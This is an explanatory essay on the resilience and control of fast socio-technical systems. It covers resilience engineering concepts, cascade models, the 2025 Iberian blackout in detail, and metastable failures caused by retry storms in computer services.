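# Resilience and control of complex systems that run faster than the people who watch them

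## What resilience means, and the two ways a system can outrun its operators

Resilience is a system's capacity to keep or regain acceptable function under disturbance, including disturbance nobody planned for. Engineers and safety scientists study it in power grids, hospitals, aviation, financial markets and computing services. The field of resilience engineering took shape in the early 2000s. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who advised the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, helped found it after several accidents at NASA, according to *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software engineering magazine Increment. Fourteen researchers attended the field's first symposium, in Sweden in 2004.

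Researchers in this field study socio-technical systems, meaning systems whose behaviour depends on equipment, people, procedures and institutions together. A commuter railway, for example, runs because the signals work, drivers and dispatchers know their jobs, and some authority pays for maintenance and limits working hours. When a signal fails, a dispatcher can authorise a driver to pass it at low speed, so the service continues more slowly. Nobody could predict that from the signalling equipment alone.

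Many safeguards in such systems depend on a person noticing trouble and stepping in. That dependence becomes a weakness when events move faster than the person can, or when the system has changed a lot since anyone last revised the safeguards.

### Four meanings of one word

"Resilience" has a reputation for meaning too many things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, called the concept "hyper-popular" and noted that proposed definitions were multiplying too. Two managers can therefore agree that a system needs more resilience and then spend the money on unrelated things.

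Woods sorted the existing uses of "resilience" into four. *Rebound* is the return to normal after a shock. *Robustness* is the capacity to withstand a known range of disturbances without loss of function. *Graceful extensibility*, a term Woods coined, is the capacity to bring extra resources to bear when a surprise exceeds what the system was built for. Its opposite is *brittleness*, a sudden collapse of performance when such a surprise occurs. A network of people and machines has *sustained adaptability* if its structure lets it keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change over the years.

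A hypothetical emergency department with twenty treatment bays and enough staff for its busiest Saturday night on record is robust within that range. Then a coach crash sends it forty casualties in twenty minutes. Woods used the same kind of event as an example in his interview with Increment. An emergency room can stretch only so far by itself, and in a mass-casualty event it needs more staff, more floor space and easier access to the hospital's diagnostic centres. Other units control these resources, so they have to recognise that the department is running out of capacity and be ready to give something up. Without such support from other units, the department is robust but has very little graceful extensibility, so it works well up to the twentieth patient and fails badly soon afterwards.

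The opposite combination is also possible. A hospital whose wards help one another well in a crisis may still lose power in an ordinary outage because nobody maintained the generator. Rebound is a separate property. A hospital can be back to normal two days after a surge that it handled terribly, so the speed of its recovery is little guide to what happened to the patients. And a hospital that copes well this year may have no spare capacity in ten years if its managers treat empty beds as waste in every budget round.

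Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, which applies the scheme to military infrastructure, gives the example of composite power poles. They are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make rebound harder.

Woods answered the complaint about the word "resilience" by separating its uses and naming the one he cared about "graceful extensibility". *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* explains why systems need it. Every system has finite resources and a changing environment, so there is a boundary beyond which its usual ways of working stop being enough. The boundary moves, and people tend to be overconfident about where it lies. Woods attributes this partly to staff throughout an organisation, who see bottlenecks coming and quietly fill the gaps, which makes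 the system look sturdier to managers than it is. Managers under pressure to produce more can then unknowingly cut the slack that the staff were using.

People may still use an old term loosely after a new one is introduced, and even specialists have revised their definitions. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Hollnagel (2009) defined a resilient system partly by its ability to perform as required after a disruption or major mishap and under continuous stress. A year later, his definition referred to "expected and unexpected conditions", a broader requirement. It is safest to say which of the four meanings is intended each time.

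### Measuring lost function

Infrastructure engineers who need a number often measure how much function a system lost and for how long. Let $Q(t)$ be the system's function at time $t$, as a percentage of full function. If the disturbance begins at $t_0$ and full function returns at $t_1$, the loss is

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[100 - Q(t)\right]\,dt$$

On a graph of function against time, $L$ is the area between a flat line at 100% and the curve of what the system delivered.

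Suppose an earthquake breaks a water main and a town's supply falls at once from 100% to 40%. It stays there for 6 hours while crews find the break, then climbs steadily back to 100% over the next 12 hours. The town loses 60 × 6 = 360 percent-hours of supply in the first 6 hours. The loss during the recovery is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 12 = 360 percent-hours. The total is 720 percent-hours, equivalent to 7.2 hours with no water.

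The formula measures rebound and robustness together. The loss would have been 360 if stronger pipes had limited the drop to 30 percentage points with the same timings, or if the crews had worked twice as fast with the same pipes. This makes the integral useful for comparing investments, but it hides differences that matter to users. A clinic with a five-hour storage tank might ration its way through 18 hours of reduced flow but run dry in a complete outage of 7.2 hours, even though the two events have the same area.

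A deeper limit is that the integral can't measure differences in resilience until an event occurs. Two towns that have never had an earthquake both have a loss of zero, even if one keeps spare pipe and drills its crews every spring while the other sold its spare pipe years ago. Woods made a similar objection to reliability figures, telling Increment that reliability is "a record from the past", useful only if we assume the future will resemble it.

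Engineers can partly work around this by simulating earthquakes and computing the expected area for each. The result covers only the disturbances that somebody thought to simulate, so it measures robustness and rebound from known events. Even the estimated probabilities of those events may be inaccurate. Woods's example is Houston, where Hurricane Harvey brought the third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. He considers surprises from events that fall outside the model altogether more important.

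Woods (2018) argues that the ability to recognise when a plan no longer fits, and to stretch or change it, must be in place before anyone needs to adapt. He would measure this ability by how much spare capacity remains for coming demands and how close the system is to saturation.

### Four abilities

Another way to assess readiness is to ask what an organisation can do. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010), Erik Hollnagel, a safety scientist and another founder of the field, treats resilience as something an organisation does rather than something it has. He concludes from this that no single measurement can represent resilience, and he breaks it into four abilities.

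*Responding* deals with what is happening now. An organisation has to detect an event, recognise it, judge that it is important enough to act on, know how and when to act, have the resources to do so, and act before it is too late. Failing at any one of these steps spoils the response.

*Monitoring* means watching for what may soon become critical, inside the organisation and around it. It needs leading indicators, signs that reliably come before trouble, because accidents can be counted only after they happen. Hollnagel warns that people who do not understand how their organisation works tend to choose indicators by loose association or spurious correlation.

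*Learning* deals with what has already happened. Hollnagel says it requires frequent opportunities, events that are somewhat alike, and a way to confirm that learning has taken place. Rare disasters meet these conditions poorly, so he recommends studying the far more numerous occasions when things go right, including near misses. He adds that people have probably learned nothing if their behaviour does not change afterwards.

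*Anticipating* means looking beyond current operations to developments such as new technology, new laws or a shift in what customers want. It goes further than conventional risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong with the organisation as it stands.

Hollnagel turns the four abilities into sets of questions, the Resilience Analysis Grid, with ratings from "excellent" to "missing". The questions cover how fast the organisation can respond and how long it can sustain the response, how it establishes that its indicators are valid, how many years ahead it looks, and whether it tries to learn continuously or only after something has happened. The right balance between the abilities varies. A fire brigade, for example, needs response more than long-range foresight. Hollnagel judges, without offering survey data, that every organisation puts some effort into responding and many put some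 into learning, but fewer keep up their monitoring through long quiet periods and very few take anticipation seriously. *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (Hollnagel, 2020) calls the same four abilities "potentials".

Unlike the loss integral, the grid can be used to assess an organisation that has not suffered a disaster. Its weakness is that the answers come from people who know the organisation well, and Woods holds that such people generally underestimate how brittle their systems are. Hollnagel also claims too much when he argues that a resilient organisation must be safe because nothing can go right and wrong at the same time. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that employees can meet an organisation's production goals very reliably while compromising safety.

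### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The structure of a system partly determines how long an organisation has to respond before it is too late. After over half of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed two dimensions for describing a system's structure.

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned and unfamiliar ways, so that operators cannot see, or cannot immediately understand, what is happening. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, traces it to features such as feedback loops, components that serve several functions at once, and instruments that give only indirect information. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex. In a linear system, by contrast, people can follow the effects of a failure.

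*Tight coupling* means that one part of a system affects the next quickly, with little slack or chance to intervene. Operators of a tightly coupled process cannot pause the work or change the order of the steps, and they can use only the substitutes that designers provided. In a loosely coupled process, they can wait, improvise or borrow resources.

Perrow treats the two dimensions as separate, and his examples fill all four combinations.

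| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure but have no way to isolate it. In a university, odd interactions happen all the time but do little harm, because another lecturer can take the class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Three Mile Island combined odd interactions with failures that were hard to isolate. Perrow counts four failures there, three of which had occurred before, and judges that operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow concluded that accidents in systems of this type are rare but inevitable, which other researchers dispute.

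The dimensions may be less independent than they appear in the table. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, because a change in one part rapidly alters the state of many others. A system's place in the table can also change. In Perrow's account, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. Ample distance between aircraft leaves time to correct a controller's mistake before it becomes dangerous.

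Interactive complexity therefore makes people take longer to work out what is wrong, and tight coupling leaves them less time to do it.

### Operating speed and growth speed

Operating speed is the rate at which events follow one another inside a running system. A system runs too fast for its operators when control is lost before they can detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. In the imaginary emergency department, forty casualties arrive over twenty minutes. A single triage nurse who needs three minutes for each will have finished with six when the last one arrives, and will take two hours to triage all forty.

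Growth speed is the rate at which a system changes, in size, capability or connections, compared with the rate at which people revise its safeguards. Suppose the number of patients rises by 5% a year and the hospital last revised its plan for surges ten years ago. Demand is now about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) than the plan assumes. The staff would not have noticed this on any single shift, because each month looked much like the one before, and they may have kept up with every patient throughout.

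Two of the patterns of breakdown that Woods describes resemble this distinction, though Woods does not draw it in these words. In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to respond as disturbances cascade, and it adapts too slowly to keep up with events. In the other pattern, an organisation gets stuck in outdated approaches and explains away the evidence that they no longer work. Woods's example is the Columbia accident, in which managers under production pressure discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries. This second pattern only partly matches the problem of growth speed, because a fast-growing system can outgrow its safeguards before anyone has evidence to discount.

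Perrow comes closer to discussing growth speed when he describes privatised industries under competitive pressure to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger", and regulators who have failed to keep up with the growing number of these systems. His example is the petrochemical industry, where accidents rose, apparently because plants expanded without enlarging their unionised workforce to match and gave the riskiest maintenance work to poorly trained contractors. He considers this explanation likely but does not test it against others.

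The two speeds call for different remedies. A device that acts in milliseconds can deal with a fast event, but somebody chose its settings for the system as it was on a particular day. More frequent reviews can keep the settings current but can't help during the twenty minutes of the surge. Reviews can also come too often. Woods told Increment that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals updated guidance several times a day, and hospital systems struggled to keep up. Over the same period, physicians built an informal network and revised their treatment of low blood oxygen as they learned. This is one expert's recollection rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that how often a safeguard should be revised depends on how quickly the people who apply it can absorb the changes.

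Growth can also turn into a problem of operating speed. Suppose that under the hospital's old plan, managers call in off-duty staff once fifteen of the twenty bays are full, and the staff take 45 minutes to arrive. When the managers wrote the plan, a bad surge took an hour to fill the last five bays, so help arrived 15 minutes before they were full. With patients arriving 63% faster, those bays fill in about 37 minutes, and help called under the same plan arrives about eight minutes too late.

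## How a local failure becomes a system-wide one

When an emergency department is full, it can divert ambulances to nearby hospitals. That protects the patients it already has, but those hospitals then receive the diverted ambulances on top of their own, and any that were nearly full will soon divert ambulances too. Engineers use the term "cascade" for a sequence like this, in which each failure makes further failures more likely.

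A failure can spread through a power grid because the load on a failed line moves to other lines. At about 3 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a 400 kV line carrying hydroelectric power from Switzerland to Italy arced to a nearby tree and automatically switched off. Its current moved to parallel lines and caused an overload there, and the cascade that followed left about 56 million people without electricity.

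A failure can also spread through the equipment that is supposed to contain it. A protective relay disconnects a power plant when the voltage becomes dangerous for the plant's machinery. This protects the plant, but the grid loses any voltage control the plant was providing, so conditions at the next plant may get worse until its relay disconnects it too. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal spread mainly in this way.

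### The branching model

Whether a cascade fizzles out or runs away depends on how many new failures each failure causes. The branching model reduces this to one number, $r$, the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure leads to $r$ failures in the next generation, $r^2$ in the generation after that, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total is

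$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

An $r$ of 0.5 gives an average of 2 failures, including the initial one. An $r$ of 0.9 gives 10, and 0.95 gives 20. The same small increase in $r$ therefore adds far more failures when $r$ is already close to 1.

At $r = 1$, each failure causes one more on average, and the sum has no finite value. Individual cascades still die out, because some generation eventually contains no failures by chance, but some grow very large first. Suppose the number of failures that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent chance events. About 8% of cascades then reach 100 failures or more at $r = 1$, compared with fewer than one in a billion at $r = 0.5$. Above $r = 1$, a cascade may never die out by itself. At $r = 1.5$ the chance of this is about 58%, and such a cascade ends only when it runs out of components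 that can fail.

Under the same assumption, 37% of initial failures cause no others even when $r$ equals 1. Operators of a grid on the edge of a runaway cascade would therefore still see many disturbances that didn't spread, and would get little warning from day-to-day operation.

Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer who studies cascading blackouts, has worked with colleagues to estimate $r$ from real events. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) uses outage records that utilities already keep. An analyst can group line outages that follow one another closely into cascades, split each cascade into generations, and divide the number of outages in each generation by the number in the generation before.

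Suppose a utility's log contains 100 cascades, with 100 initial outages, 25 in the next generation, 10 in the one after and 5 in the last. Earlier outages caused 40 of the 140, so $r$ is about 0.29 and the average cascade has 1.4 outages. But the ratio of each generation to the one before it rises from 0.25 to 0.4 to 0.5. Dobson and colleagues have found that real cascades tend to follow this pattern. Most stop almost immediately, and the few that continue spread more readily, plausibly because each outage weakens the grid. A planner who used one average value of $r$ would estimate the typical cascade correctly but underestimate the large ones.

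Researchers have tried to relax the model's simplest assumptions. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) lets the extra load on the surviving components depend on how much the failed one was carrying, and still solves the model as a generalised branching process. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) counts several kinds of outage that affect one another. Even so, $r$ summarises how failures multiply but doesn't show why one component affects another, so an engineer can't tell from it which part to strengthen.

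### Networks that depend on each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues proposed an influential model of two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computer servers that control them. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

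The cascade starts when a random share of the power stations fails. Their partner servers stop too, which cuts some of the remaining servers off from the main cluster. Those servers then fail, and so do their partner power stations. This isolates more power stations, and failures spread back and forth between servers and power stations until no more nodes fail.

The mathematics shows why two coupled networks behave so differently from one. Take a single network whose links are placed at random, with an average of $k$ links per node. Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and $S$ the share still working at the end. A node works at the end if it survived and at least one of its links leads to the working cluster, so

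$$S = p\left(1 - e^{-kS}\right)$$

With two such networks coupled one to one, the node's partner must have a link to the working cluster in its own network as well. The condition applies twice:

$$S = p\left(1 - e^{-kS}\right)^2$$

With an average of four links per node, the single network shrinks smoothly as damage increases and disappears only when 75% of its nodes have failed. The coupled pair still has about 31% of its nodes working when the initial damage is just under 39%, but a little more damage takes it to zero. A single network with that much damage would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

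*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also contrasts the continuous breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones. A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links and most have few. But Buldyrev and colleagues also found that this uneven pattern makes two networks more vulnerable when they depend on each other.

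The model is a good warning about hidden dependence, but its assumptions are strict. A real control centre may have batteries, and a power station may run for a while without instructions. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, also considers networks that depend on each other only partly.

A more basic objection to predicting blackouts from the shape of a network alone is that the next line to fail may be far from the last one. A disease can pass only between people who meet, but electricity redistributes itself over every available path, according to physical laws. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph That Is Not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015), which Dobson co-wrote, replaces the map of the grid with a diagram of which outages tend to follow which. Two lines can be neighbours in this influence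 graph without being connected in the grid.

A simulation with accurate physics can still miss a system-wide failure if it leaves out the process that spreads it. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), studies of cascading outages usually focus on power redistribution, line overloads and line protection. In Spain, however, the failure spread as voltage rose and generators disconnected.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

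At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The lost demand was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, convened 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, who published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve both cascading generator disconnections and rising voltage.

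Grid voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. A long transmission line supplies reactive power when it carries little current, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

Spain had ordinary spring weather and was exporting about 5 GW. The voltage had been growing more variable since about 9 a.m., according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report. At 12:03, power and voltage on the peninsula began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced these swings to power converters in one area of southern Spain. At 12:19, a slower and more familiar oscillation began, in which large areas of the European grid swung against each other about once every five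 seconds.

Operators in Spain and France followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), they connected more lines, reduced the flow between the two countries and set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. These steps reduced the oscillations but left the lines carrying less power, and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, during the low-voltage phases of the oscillations. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kV, within the normal range.

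Then the voltage began to climb. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the useful power they produced, whatever the voltage. A plant producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the grid needed it to absorb 30. At the same time, small wind and solar units disconnected or reduced output, and demand from local distribution grids rose, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected. The panel put the combined effect of these smaller changes at about 525 MW.

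At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the others. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected next, followed by wind and solar plants in five provinces supplying at least 928 MW. These three losses roughly correspond to generations in the branching model. The second was about 2.0 times the first, and the third about 1.3 times the second. Megawatts are only a stand-in for the number of failures, but this growth is consistent with an $r$ above 1.

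Spain had now lost over 2.5 GW, and the frequency fell. The peninsula's generators lost synchronism, or fell out of step, with those in the rest of Europe. Relays cut the alternating-current lines to France. Operators had put the direct-current link in constant-power mode to calm the oscillations, so it kept exporting power from the collapsing grid for three more seconds.

### Where people had time to act

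The time available to the operators shrank from hours to seconds.

| Time | What happened | Time until the next row |
|---|---|---|
| From about 9:00 | Voltage becomes more variable | About 3 hours |
| 12:03 | Fast oscillation begins | 16 minutes |
| 12:19 | Slow oscillation begins and lasts 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins its final climb | 57 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | Granada transformer disconnects | 19 seconds |
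| 12:33:16 | Badajoz plants disconnect | 1 second |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect | 2 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Loss of synchronism, with load shedding under way | 2 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 3 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France stops | |

During the morning, people could still have changed the outcome by bringing in more plants able to control voltage. The number scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. EPRI also listened to recordings of calls between control rooms. Operators at the transmission company knew that the south was short of such plants, and they said the order in which the market selects plants made it harder to get more. The recordings do not show whether they thought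 they had the authority to override the market's selection.

Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in how blame is shared, paid for EPRI's review, and Endesa supplied the recordings. EPRI's account of the control room therefore needs some caution, though the panel also found a shortage of voltage control.

After 12:03, operators had time to carry out an agreed procedure, and did so, but they had less chance to find out how it was affecting the voltage. EPRI counted over a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Even spread evenly over six hours, a hundred actions would mean one every 3.6 minutes, while the software that typically checks a grid for hidden risks runs every 5 or 10 minutes. The grid may repeatedly have changed before anyone had an analysis of its current state. EPRI does not know which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

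ENTSO-E calls the measures against the oscillations successful. EPRI, however, estimated that the oscillations had almost no natural damping and concluded that operators had treated only the symptoms. It also asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants, which other countries often use for this purpose and which start much faster than gas plants.

After 12:32:00, operators had too little time to correct the problem manually. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at that point, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The rest could have absorbed reactive power, but an operator had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it in. A quick operator might conceivably have connected one in the 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected, but nobody could have done anything useful in the one second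 between the Badajoz trips and the next group.

Europe's official scale for grid incidents also works on a slower timescale. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage on this from the panel's report. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not count the overvoltage that helped bring down the grid. The earlier oscillations did not exceed any of its limits either.

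### How protecting each plant endangered the grid

Overvoltage can damage equipment, so a plant owner has good reason to install a relay that disconnects the plant in time. But many relays faced the same rising voltage, and each plant that disconnected to protect itself raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

Spain's rules left very little room between normal operating voltages and those at which generators could disconnect. The usual upper limit for 400 kV grids in Europe is 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kV for others, compared with 15 or 20 kV under the usual European limit.

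Some plants disconnected before voltage reached these thresholds. The panel found some relays set below the required level, and others that acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the transmission side was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. Janusz Bialek's analysis of the blackout, reported in *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026), also lists unnecessarily low overvoltage protection settings among the causes.

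Where the owner measures the voltage also matters. EPRI notes that many renewable plants connect to the transmission grid through shared substations owned by third parties. A rapid change on the 400 kV side of such a substation can produce an overvoltage on its 220 kV side, where the protection acts. A control room that sees an acceptable voltage on the main grid may therefore have no warning that a plant is about to disconnect.

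Rooftop solar systems posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Grid operators could not see or control most of them. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed the systems were disconnecting as transmission voltage rose. Losing one household's panels makes no difference to a national grid, but thousands of inverters with similar settings can disconnect together.

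Slower or less sensitive relays would not necessarily have been better. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with preventing the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe. Separating the peninsula from France removed the Iberian grid's last support, but the rest of the continent saw no significant disturbance.

### Why the emergency defences did not stop it

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, which disconnects groups of customers when the grid's frequency drops. Frequency usually falls because there is too little generation, and reducing demand restores the balance. Carbon Brief reports that load shedding began as the frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz towards 48 Hz. According to the panel, it worked as designed but could not stop the collapse.

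Load shedding came late because it was triggered by a symptom that appeared only after the voltage cascade had removed a large amount of generation. It was also poorly suited to the cause, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can accelerate the collapse of a grid that already has overvoltage, though it is describing grids in general and does not claim to have measured the effect in Spain.

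Heavy spinning generators give a grid inertia, which slows changes in frequency. The panel found in simulations that the peninsula would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values" (quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026), although some commentators had blamed solar and wind power for providing too little inertia. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Simulations can't replay the day exactly, but this result fits the recorded sequence, in which the voltage rose before the frequency fell.

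Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity of the links to other countries would not have stopped the blackout either, according to The Sun Malaysia. That applies to this event, but it is harder to say how much interconnection is best in general.

### Findings, responsibility and repairs

The panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout and none would have done so alone. It found that these factors included renewable plants that could not respond to voltage and several large conventional generators that delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. Perrow similarly attributed the Three Mile Island accident to interacting failures.

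Many factors contributed to the blackout, but UKERC, a British energy research centre, argues that the problem was foreseeable. Renewable plants were technically capable of controlling voltage, but the rules did not require them to. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. The existing procedure dated from 2000, according to Cándido in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. The mismatch between old rules and a changed grid had been building up for years, although the blackout itself took seconds. The regulator, the CNMC, approved a revised procedure soon after the blackout and denies having shelved the update.

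Accounts written or funded by the companies involved tend to blame others. Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a review of overvoltage settings at power plants and said that load shedding on its grid had worked correctly. EPRI's account, funded by two power plant owners, focused on how the grid operator managed the voltage. The panel's report supports parts of both accounts, but the panel's mandate excluded assigning liability.

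The CNMC had opened 66 proceedings by mid-May 2026, most of them against Red Eléctrica and three large power companies. It said that opening these cases did not by itself mean any company had caused the blackout, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*. By December it had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

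The panel's main recommendations address the chain of events that led to the failure. Generators should adjust reactive power in response to voltage, and grid operators should connect shunt reactors automatically. Spain should keep to the 420 kV limit, and someone should check that relay settings at power plants suit the grid as a whole. Defence plans should respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as to low frequency. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone adopts them.

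There is some evidence that automatic switching can be fast enough. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 during which 35 devices that supply or absorb reactive power switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. That fault was a different kind of event, so it doesn't prove the same equipment would have saved the Iberian grid.

Countries other than Spain also need such changes. The panel noted that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

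### Sixteen hours to undo ninety seconds

The collapse took about 90 seconds from the start of the final voltage rise. Fully restoring the transmission grid took almost 12 hours in Portugal, until 12:22 a.m. the next day, and more than 15 hours in Spain, until about 4 a.m.

Restoration is slow because most power plants need electricity to start. Engineers in Spain brought in power from France and Morocco. They also used plants that can start without outside power, known as black-start plants, to energise small islands of the grid that they could later join together. Several of these islands failed, including some in Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. Solar plants that operators could not control made the islands unstable by feeding in power at the wrong moment.

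The restoration also exposed a dependence of the kind Buldyrev and colleagues had modelled. Engineers needed telephones to coordinate the return of electricity, but voice systems at distribution companies and power plants failed in the blackout. The dependence was only partial, because the transmission operators' own systems kept working, but it still slowed the recovery. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of independent backup for communications and realistic black-start tests every three years. In October 2026, the CNMC warned that Spain's restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

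## Why some failures persist after their cause has gone

After the Iberian blackout the grid had no power, and engineers had to restart it piece by piece. Computer services can fail while still running, a condition that Brooker (2021), an engineer at the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes as "Up, but down. Working, but broken." The surge or fault that disrupted the service has passed and the machines are running at full capacity, yet almost no users get a response.

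Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, proposed a common explanation for such events. A metastable failure is a collapse that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. The system begins in a *vulnerable state*, in which it handles its normal load but could not recover from a large enough upset. A *trigger*, such as a burst of demand or a loss of capacity, temporarily overloads it. The overload then starts a *sustaining effect*, a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded by creating extra work or reducing capacity. A researcher quoted by the University of New Hampshire compares such a system to an upright cereal box, which takes much more effort to set up again than to knock over.

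Operators usually choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Engineers put a cache, a fast store of recent answers, in front of it. If the cache answers 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database every second, ten times what it can handle. The requests time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache, and the database stays overloaded.

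### A server that works for nobody

The most common sustaining effect is the retry storm. Programs that get no answer usually send their request again. This is sensible when a message has gone missing, but when the server is overloaded, the repeated requests add to the overload.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that has waited 5 seconds gives up and tries again, up to five times. The abandoned request stays in the queue, and the server still processes it. Demand rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The researchers ran the simulation once with a queue that could hold 150 requests and once with a limit of 35.

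The result depends on how long a request waits in a full queue. If the queue holds $q$ requests and the server handles $\mu$ a second, the wait is about

$$W = \frac{q}{\mu}$$

With a limit of 150, the wait in a full queue is 15 seconds. During the surge, at least 5 requests a second arrive beyond what the server can handle, so the queue fills within half a minute. From then on, the server answers requests whose senders gave up 10 seconds earlier. When demand falls back to 5 a second, each new request still fails and leads to as many as five retries. The server can receive up to 5 × 6 = 30 requests a second, three times its capacity, so the queue stays full. In the simulation, the server remained stuck long after the surge ended.

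With a limit of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds. The server rejects many requests during the surge, but each one it accepts still has a client waiting for the answer. After the surge, it completes 10 useful requests a second while only 5 new ones arrive. It uses the spare capacity to work through the remaining retries.

Without retries, even the longer queue would have shrunk by 5 requests a second after the surge and emptied in 30 seconds. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, point out that the simplest standard queueing model, which has no retries, cannot produce a metastable failure. Its queue tends to drain if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, and to grow if they arrive more quickly. They suggest that this partly explains why queueing theorists have paid so little attention to the problem.

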